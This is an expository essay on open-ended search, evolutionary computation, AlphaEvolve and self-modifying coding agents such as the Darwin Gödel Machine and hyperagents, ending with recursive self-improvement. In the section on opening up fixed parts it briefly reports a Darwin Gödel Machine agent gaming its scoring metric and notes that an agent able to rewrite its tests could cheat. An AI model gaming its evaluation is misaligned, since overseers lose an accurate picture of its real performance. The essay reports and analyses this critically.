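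Giving the model many invented personalities produced the best score in the table for variety of subjects, higher even than the human figure, but that score is partly due to a failure of the measure. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those archives consisted of busy, meaningless patterns. The measure relied on another model to write a caption for every image, and its captions for these patterns varied widely. Similar failures are a risk in any system in which one model judges what another has made.

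A more basic objection is that such a judge can only repeat human taste. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that we cannot assume today's language models have a universal sense of what is interesting, and that a fully autonomous search would have to recognize promising directions where human intuition offers no guidance. A judge trained on the record of past discoveries may reject the next stepping stone because it doesn't resemble anything that led to a discovery before. A population of models may not avoid this problem. In *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, many language-model agents share a world without a set objective. The paper on compression progress argues that, in proposals of this general kind, social interaction only spreads the problem of judging interest over many agents.

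Hughes and colleagues would accept part of the objection without seeing it as a problem. They want artefacts that are valuable to people, and they worry that an open-ended system in a field as broad as mathematics would otherwise end up producing obscure theorems. On that view, the judge's purpose is to apply human taste.

Current judges may not reproduce human taste very well. The Picbreeder models had narrower preferences than the site's visitors. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compares a language model's judgments with mathematicians' selections. It finds that the model and a set of simple computable features complement each other, so the model alone misses something mathematicians look for. The paper also points out that many exploring agents rely on a model's judgment without checking it against what people choose.

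Human taste has an advantage over a more original judge because it favors products that people can learn from. An open-ended system by definition produces things its designers can't predict, and Hughes and colleagues regard steering such a system without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem. They add that if its products become too strange for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for those people, and they can no longer supervise it properly.

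## Random mutation and informed change

In an evolutionary search, language models can propose changes as well as judge them. Their proposals differ from random mutations because the models have been trained on a great deal of code, which may make the changes they propose more likely to help. Mutation in nature is blind, in that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. A search that uses informed changes may be closer to ordinary engineering than to evolution, so it is useful to know how much blind variation and selection can do on their own.

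### How much a population can learn from selection

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay used a deliberately simple model to estimate how much a population learns. Each individual has a genome of *G* bits, each either good (1) or bad (0). Fitness is the number of good bits. In each generation the population doubles, and the less fit half dies before reproducing. MacKay measured learning by the rise in the average number of good bits.

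If offspring differ from their parents only through mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. Good mutations that arise in different individuals can't end up in the same descendant, so most of them disappear when one lineage replaces the others. Sex lets these mutations combine, and the gain can then reach the order of √*G* bits per generation.

The square root comes from the spread between individuals. If a share *f* of the bits is good, the number of good bits varies between individuals by about √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*). Removing the less fit half raises the average by a fixed fraction of that spread, and mixing the survivors' genes restores most of the spread for the next round. In a large population the gain per generation works out at about

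0.62 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*).

With 10,000 bits, half of them good, the gain is about 31 bits in the first generation. Nearly all the population's bits would be good after about 250 generations, compared with 5,000 generations at a gain of one bit per generation.

The physicist Robert Worden had published a much lower limit in 1995. If each pair has *N* offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, whether or not it reproduces sexually. The limit is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. Worden counted only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. For example, a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit.

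Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, conceded that his derivation was not rigorous but called MacKay's assumption of additive fitness "absurd". A protein doesn't work a little better each time one of its amino acids is corrected, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if a single enzyme fails. So he thought fitness was more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

The zeros are a serious problem for MacKay, but multiplication alone isn't, because his selection step depends only on how individuals rank. If every good bit multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding one, the ranking and the result would be the same. His assumption that effects add up is also close to true for some real traits, such as human height, which depends on thousands of genetic variants with small effects. His √*G* is therefore best read as the rate for a favourable case, in which many small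 improvements are available and don't interfere with each other. The weasel program is another such case. The online discussion behind *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* also moved from a one-bit limit towards a square-root law after someone ran simulations.

Worden applied his limit to the human brain, whose design he expected to gain less than one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, the past two million years contain 80,000 generations, so the brain would have gained less than 10 kilobytes of new design. He concluded that this was very little compared with the design mammals already had. Zador reached a similar view from anatomy, but Worden's argument depends on his limit, which is disputed.

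Both limits apply to information that enters through selection, but a search can also get information from whatever proposes the changes. Suppose one random edit in 1,000 improves a program. A blind search needs about 1,000 tests to find one. An editor whose proposals work one time in ten needs about ten, because it already has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of the information that the blind search must get from testing.

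### Why some bodies evolve more easily

Even in nature, the effects of random mutations on the body aren't random. As a leg develops, its muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit the bone. A mutation that lengthens the bone therefore tends to produce a longer leg that works. If the muscles and nerves each needed a matching mutation, useful changes to legs would be extremely rare. Biologists use the word evolvability for how readily a system produces useful heritable variants.

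A mutation's effect also depends on how genes are controlled. Many genes have several switches, stretches of DNA that turn the gene on in different parts of the body. In sticklebacks, a gene called *Pitx1* helps to build the pelvis and other structures. Several freshwater populations independently lost their pelvic spines because mutations deleted the switch that turns the gene on in the pelvis. The gene still works elsewhere in these fish, so the rest of the body develops normally. A mutation that destroyed the gene itself would have done far more damage.

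Development can also make some useful forms hard to reach, and Watson and colleagues note that selection among individuals might just as easily lead to this kind of development.

### Can evolution learn?

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 2016 that evolution can improve its own variation by a process equivalent to learning. In a simple kind of neural network, learning strengthens the connections between units that are active together, so the network can later restore a whole pattern from part of it. Genes are similarly connected because they turn one another on and off, and mutations change the strength of these connections.

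A hypothetical animal benefits from long legs only if it also has a long neck, and from short legs only if it also has a short one. The environment sometimes favours the tall form and sometimes the short form. A mutation that makes one gene control both lengths has an immediate benefit, because fewer offspring are mismatched. It also lets a single further mutation switch the animal from one good form to the other when conditions change again. Over many such changes, the network of genes comes to produce the combinations that selection has favoured before.

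Selection still can't look ahead, but Watson and Szathmáry reply that learners, too, can learn only from the past. A student who has practised algebra can solve new equations as long as they resemble the old ones.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits that had to check whether inputs *x* and *y* differed and whether *w* and *z* differed. The target alternated every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs". The circuits evolved a separate part for each comparison, so each change of target required only a small adjustment, which they usually found within a few generations. Alternating between targets with no common parts did not generally have this effect. So selection without foresight can prepare a population for new conditions, but only if those conditions are built from the same parts as the old ones. Biologists don't know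 how much of life's evolvability arose this way.

### A learning algorithm from random edits

Engineers can test blind variation on programs directly. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. All three were empty at the start of the search.

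The search picked a few candidates at random and copied the best of them with a random change, such as inserting an instruction or altering one of its inputs. It then removed the oldest candidate from the population. It scored candidates by how well they learned a set of small tasks. Real and colleagues estimated that, even for trivial tasks, acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹².

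The search nevertheless found small neural networks that trained themselves by gradient descent. On tasks with small photographs, it then found refinements that researchers already used, such as averaging a network's parameters over many training steps. When training data was scarce, it added noise that stopped the network from relying too much on individual examples.

The search found these techniques without being given them, which makes *AutoML-Zero* one of the better demonstrations of what random mutation can do in a computer. But the researchers chose the operations, the three-part structure and the tasks. The search also needed enormous numbers of candidates to find ideas that were already in textbooks.

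In 2026, Yu and colleagues attempted something comparable, using language models instead of random mutation. Their system started from a naive template for an optimiser, a program that searches for the best settings in some problem. After only 100 rounds of editing, its best versions outscored the hand-designed optimisers in the comparison. The template was already a working program with a neural network and a training procedure, which made the task much easier than starting from nothing. Even so, 100 random edits would have had no hope of achieving what these informed edits did.

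### How AlphaEvolve works

Joel Lehman and his colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model trained on code could serve as the mutation step in an evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023, evolving one short function at a time. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three values per dimension, such that no three points are in a line. The previous record was 496.

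AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced, can edit whole programs. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a working program to start from, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with some other earlier programs and their scores.
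3. The model proposes an edit. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast model, Gemini Flash, provides many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, provides fewer and better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Cheap tests come first, so that a bad program fails before it uses much computing time.
5. Promising programs go into the database. It keeps different kinds of program, as MAP-Elites does, and separate populations that occasionally exchange members. Then the system returns to step 2.

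#### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

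The saving compounds because the same method can be used on blocks within blocks. Matrices with 4,096 rows need six levels, so the new method uses (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88 times as many multiplications. This doesn't make it 12 per cent faster on a real computer, since additions and memory access also take time.

AlphaEvolve started with a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, and evolved it into a better one. The improved program, not the language model, found the 48 products.

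Experts soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced this to 46 in 1970. Their methods require that *ab* = *ba*, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so they can't be used to multiply larger matrices block by block. AlphaEvolve's claim still holds, but it is narrower than being the first method to use 48 multiplications. Within weeks of the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers.

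#### Google's own computers

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are idle, or the reverse, and the unused capacity is wasted. They report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is a short piece of code that engineers can read and check.

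In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it made its own underlying models slightly faster to train. But the feedback is weak. If every round saved another 1 per cent, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. Google measured these gains on its own systems, so outsiders can't easily check them.

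#### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. Some of these improvements were small. For example, the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 equal spheres touching a central sphere, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

AlphaEvolve set another record in a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, raising the bound to 1.1584. Within days, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.17305 with an explicit construction. Fan Zheng then improved on that slightly, and neither of them needed a language model for the search.

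In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They noted that formulating a problem well, or giving the system a relevant theorem, could determine whether it found an improvement or got stuck.

### What people have to supply

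AlphaEvolve's edits draw on the human writing its language models were trained on, and people add more knowledge when they describe the problem. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. It reached the best published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

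Experts also have to work out what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

The method also requires automatic scoring. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users must supply working code and the measures by which to improve it. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the task was to speed up calculations on encrypted data, and the evaluator could compile, run and time each version. Nobody can score a theory of history this way, and if a drug needs a two-year trial, there is time for very few rounds. A proof can be scored only in part, because software can check one written in a formal language but can't assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

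Even a precise score can mislead. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored the winning programs from a set of programming contests, using hidden tests. Two of the four systems they studied had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning their programs improved on the visible tests but not in general. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's visible score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

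### How much the evolutionary part adds

Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of AlphaEvolve. In one version, the model always received the original program and never built on earlier successes. That version did worse than the full system on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. Accumulating changes helped on both tasks, but two tasks chosen by the system's designers are only weak evidence that it helps in general.

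In a broader comparison, Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve against two very simple alternatives. Random sampling generates many separate programs with a model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also includes some earlier programs in the prompt, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference. Higher is better except in the first row.

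| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest smallest triangle between points | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

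The comparison has limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and either of those, or its search method, could explain its lead on the touching spheres. But on several of these problems, the model could get as far with hardly any selection, so a strong result from an evolutionary system is not enough to show that evolution helped.

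Reformulating a problem mattered more. For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the earlier bound of 0.3523 by 0.0002. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. People had to make this change because the formulation was fixed for all of these systems.

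Selection can also pick the wrong winner when scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used the methods to design ways of combining a language model's answers to competition mathematics questions, and tested each design three times during the search. The winning designs had often been lucky. On new questions, they did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This suggests that the search procedure can make a difference, even if a complicated one isn't always better than a simple one.

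Pelleriti and colleagues examined records of 121 search runs of 100 rounds each. The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. Most of the other edits produced nothing useful. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score.

They then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used 24 trials of a standard method to tune only the numbers in them. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the run's final winner. In one, it scored 0.886, against 0.521 for the winner. Evolution may have been useful for finding the structure of these programs, but it was an inefficient way to adjust their numbers.

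### Inheriting what was learned

Informed edits resemble the evolution that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck described in 1809, in which offspring inherit improvements that their parents acquired during life. In his theory, a blacksmith's children would be born with stronger arms. Animals rarely inherit traits this way, because exercise and learning don't rewrite the useful parts of the DNA in eggs and sperm. In AlphaEvolve, a model can read how a program performed, correct a weakness and pass the corrected code to the next generation. Human culture works in a similar way, but each child has to learn the improvement again.

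AlphaEvolve still meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, since its programs vary, pass on their code and leave different numbers of descendants. Godfrey-Smith's qualification matters more here than it did for bacteria. Selection explains less of the result when the proposals are better. It explained nearly everything in *AutoML-Zero* apart from what the researchers had built in, but sometimes almost nothing in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments.

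These systems also discard more information than they need to. Turing noted that evolution can't keep track of the combinations it has already tried, but a computer can. But Pelleriti and colleagues found that in a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines a model added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five rounds before. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A program's descendants inherit its code but not the reasons why lines were deleted, so Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier versions removed.

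## Machines that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve edits programs that people then use for other purposes. If a program edits itself instead, an improvement may also make it better at finding the next one. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this possibility. The idea had an exact mathematical form long before any program could usefully rewrite itself.

### Changing only what can be proved

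In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and it doesn't have to be very good. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as given, about four things:

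- the hardware, including what each instruction does to the memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever the designer knows about the environment
- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine carries out that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

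A machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show both that the new code is better than the present code and that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could call every change the machine makes globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

Suppose the initial code checks whether a number is prime by trying every smaller number as a divisor. A rewrite could stop at the square root, because if a number is the product of two others, at least one of them is no larger than its square root. For a prime near a million, this takes about 1,000 divisions instead of about a million. The proof that both versions give the same answer is a few lines long. The method suits this kind of change, though the machine would still have to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better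 rewrite.

For most useful changes to a modern agent, nobody knows how to prove in advance that they will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model was trained and on the tasks it is given. A proof would need axioms about which bugs people will report, and would have to derive the behaviour of a network with billions of parameters across all of them.

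Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some good rewrites. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems too hasty, since people adopt unproven changes all the time by trying them and keeping the ones that work. They sometimes keep bad ones as a result, which a Gödel machine with correct axioms would never do.

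### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR included it in 2026. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and a short Python scaffold. The scaffold offers two tools, one for running commands and one that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

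1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes its child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. It begins with ten, adds 50 more if the child can still edit code, and gives the most promising agents another 140.
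5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The choice of parent balances success against novelty. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20 per cent gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the weaker agent, if still childless, is almost as likely to be the next parent. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task.

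The main experiment tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced scored 51.0 per cent. People had designed that agent by hand. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

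Most of the changes would be familiar to a software engineer. The agents could now view selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose between them. One edit added a check for answers that were empty or changed only the test files.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The archive kept both, but a rule that admitted only improvements would have cut off the lineage. Avida's programs similarly reached EQU through a harmful mutation.

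On Polyglot, the winning agent scored 38.0 per cent on the small samples of tasks that the system used to judge agents during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the search had probably favoured some changes that happened to suit the samples.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and 41 of the 80 child agents could still edit code, so testing must have accounted for most of the total cost.

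### Where the gain came from

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. In one, the starting agent made every edit, so the agents improved but the agent editing them didn't. Another always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The last had no archive and continued from the newest version that could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
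|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Nearly two thirds of the gain was therefore possible without self-improvement in the strict sense, using only a fixed editor and a good way of choosing what to edit. Self-editing may account for the other 11 points.

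The score hardly rose without the archive, but this is a weak test of the archive's importance because the version without it built on the newest agent even when that agent had become worse. A fairer comparison is with the version that always built on the best agent, which scored about ten points lower than the full system.

These differences are uncertain because, with 200 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by three or four points. The paper reports repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent. The full system also cost more than twice as much as the versions without self-editing or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. All three produced the same number of agents, but more of the full system's agents worked and went on to the expensive tests.

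Self-editing also seems to have increased the number of working agents. In the full system, 41 of 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the starting agent did all the editing. In the version without an archive, only 26 could, even though the agents edited themselves. Self-editing seems to help only if the system can abandon an agent that has damaged its own ability to edit.

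Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved scaffolds with other language models. The best SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, and that of o3-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised the scores of two versions of Claude by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. The researchers take both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the SWE-bench figures support this much better than the Polyglot ones do.

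### Opening up the fixed parts

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the agent's scaffold and keeps the language model frozen. People chose the benchmark, which makes the process look more like selective breeding than natural selection. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and admitting children, or the instructions for diagnosing failures. Some of these limits are useful. In a side experiment, one agent gamed the metric it was scored on, and an agent that could rewrite the test could cheat more easily. Later systems have loosened several of the limits, usually one at a time.

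#### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent may be good at fixing bugs but bad at improving agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore scores whole lineages of agents. The "Huxley" in its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agents A and B each have three working children. A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its children have solved 15 of 60. B has solved 8 of 20, and its children have solved 36 of 60. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be almost three times as likely to choose A as the next parent, because its choice depends on an agent's own score rather than its children's scores. Yet A and its children together have solved 27 of 80 tasks, or 34 per cent, while B and its children have solved 44 of 80, or 55 per cent.

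As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to breed from by drawing a random number for each one and picking the highest. Each number comes from a distribution based on the successes and failures of the agent's lineage. A lineage with few results has a wide distribution, so its agents still have a chance of being chosen. The system also saves money by testing agents one task at a time and concentrating on the promising ones.

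According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing a lineage's true potential would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that potential from existing descendants, and a promising agent may not have any yet.

Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but gave the editor more information. Their system can show an agent its attempts at two different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake. It can also show the agent how a member of another lineage handled a task that the agent had failed. The agent then adapts that approach to its own code. Like sex in MacKay's model, this combines improvements from separate lineages, although no code passes directly between them.

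With these additions, a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The same scaffold reached 96.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scaffold can therefore cause much of what looks like a limit of the model. Scores this high also leave little room to observe further improvement.

#### Editing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is reasonable for programming tasks, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent could become a better poet without getting better at changing its own code.

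A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other proposes and makes changes to the whole program, including itself. The second part has access to the full archive of earlier agents and their results, so it takes over the diagnosis that fixed instructions controlled in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine. They did much better at judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, where the Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly unless people customised it. They also developed better ways of improving themselves, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking the results of earlier changes.

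In one experiment, researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They were still good at producing better graders. When the researchers transferred the hyperagents' two parts separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes. So these systems can learn something about how to improve that applies to more than one task.

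In *Hyperagents*, the language models stayed frozen, and the tasks and scoring method were fixed. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments. The paper states that the results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

#### Choosing changes without testing how well they work

Testing was the main expense in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to do without it. Their method, ELITE, has four steps:

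1. The agent examines its own code and proposes several separate improvements.
2. It implements each one in a fresh copy of the same parent.
3. A language model reads the working copies and looks for changes that fit together. It sets aside those that conflict, duplicate one another, add needless complexity or remain unfinished.
4. It builds the compatible changes into one new agent. If that agent fails a basic check, the parent stays in place.

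The checks confirm that the code compiles, its parts load and the main program runs, but they don't measure how well an agent solves problems. Performance collapsed without them, so the method still depends on some testing.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE, respectively. Their leads over ELITE amount to fewer than two tasks each, so the result doesn't show that the two older systems are better.

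ELITE is also the system that least resembles evolution. Its copies vary, and the new agent inherits from them, but copies that perform better don't leave more descendants. Instead, a language model reads the designs and chooses what to combine. This worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of the improvement in such systems comes from the language model's existing knowledge of good software. The approach may work less well for changes whose effects can't be judged by reading the code.

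### How evolution changed its own machinery

No animal or plant other than humans plans changes to its offspring's genes, and people have only recently begun to edit genes in human embryos. The closest thing in nature is probably CRISPR, a defence found in many bacteria. When a virus attacks, a bacterium can insert a short piece of the virus's DNA into its own genome. Its descendants inherit the piece and can use it to recognise the same virus. This change is useful, heritable and far from random, but CRISPR can add only pieces of invading DNA, and it is itself a product of natural selection.

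Selection has also altered how often mutations occur. Living things have enzymes that correct errors in copying DNA, and the genes for these enzymes can mutate too. In Lenski's experiment, six of the twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates after their DNA repair became faulty. Most of the extra mutations were harmful. But occasionally a cell with faulty repair got a beneficial mutation, and because these bacteria reproduce asexually, the repair fault spread along with it. In at least one population the mutation rate later fell, probably because large improvements had become scarce while harmful mutations kept occurring.

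The comparison with hyperagents holds quite well here. In both cases, the process that produces changes can itself change, and a new version of that process succeeds or fails only through the variants it produces. Neither can predict whether a new way of making changes will help. But a hyperagent can read its record and try to work out what went wrong, while a bacterium with faulty DNA repair just makes more errors.

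The archive has no good counterpart in nature. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the genetic diversity of a population, but a population doesn't keep its ancestors alive. Lenski's freezer is a closer match, because the archive also lets a search return to earlier versions. The search can then recover from an edit that breaks a program's ability to edit itself, whereas a natural lineage that damages its own copying machinery usually dies out.

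Some biologists think that life has become better at evolving over time. The timeline from the first cells to humans is weak evidence that evolution's changes to its own machinery made later progress faster. Progress may seem to speed up along that timeline, but people picked its events because they led to humans, and we know far more about recent ones.

### Do the gains compound?

In Good's argument, each machine designs a better one, and the process runs away. Whether it runs away depends on how the growing difficulty of further improvements compares with the machines' growing ability. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to *A*^φ, where *A* is how good the technology is and φ measures the combined strength of all the feedback. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before.

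If φ is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If φ is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If φ is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first took one year, the formula would then predict infinitely many within about three and a half years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but there could be a lot of progress before then.

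#### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that sustained acceleration is rare, so people who predict it need strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect that growth would not keep accelerating.

Good ideas tend to become harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. Continuing to double the density of computer chips on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress can also run into bottlenecks, because speeding up one stage of a process doesn't speed up the slow stages. Performance also often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added only a roughly constant number of rating points.

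These are sound reasons to reject Good's "unquestionably", but they don't settle whether acceleration will happen, because most of the evidence comes from research by people. A better chip makes its designers a little more productive, whereas a better AI model might add the equivalent of thousands of researchers, since a company can run many copies of it. Research effort could therefore grow faster than ideas become harder to find. The dispute is about which effect is larger, and settling it requires measurements.

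#### What the laboratories report

Most of the available figures come from the companies that build the models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

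That share doesn't translate directly into speed. If models did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would get done only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The effect could be larger if the models also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other figures. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The amount of code each of the company's engineers added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a comparison of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by models for internal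 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

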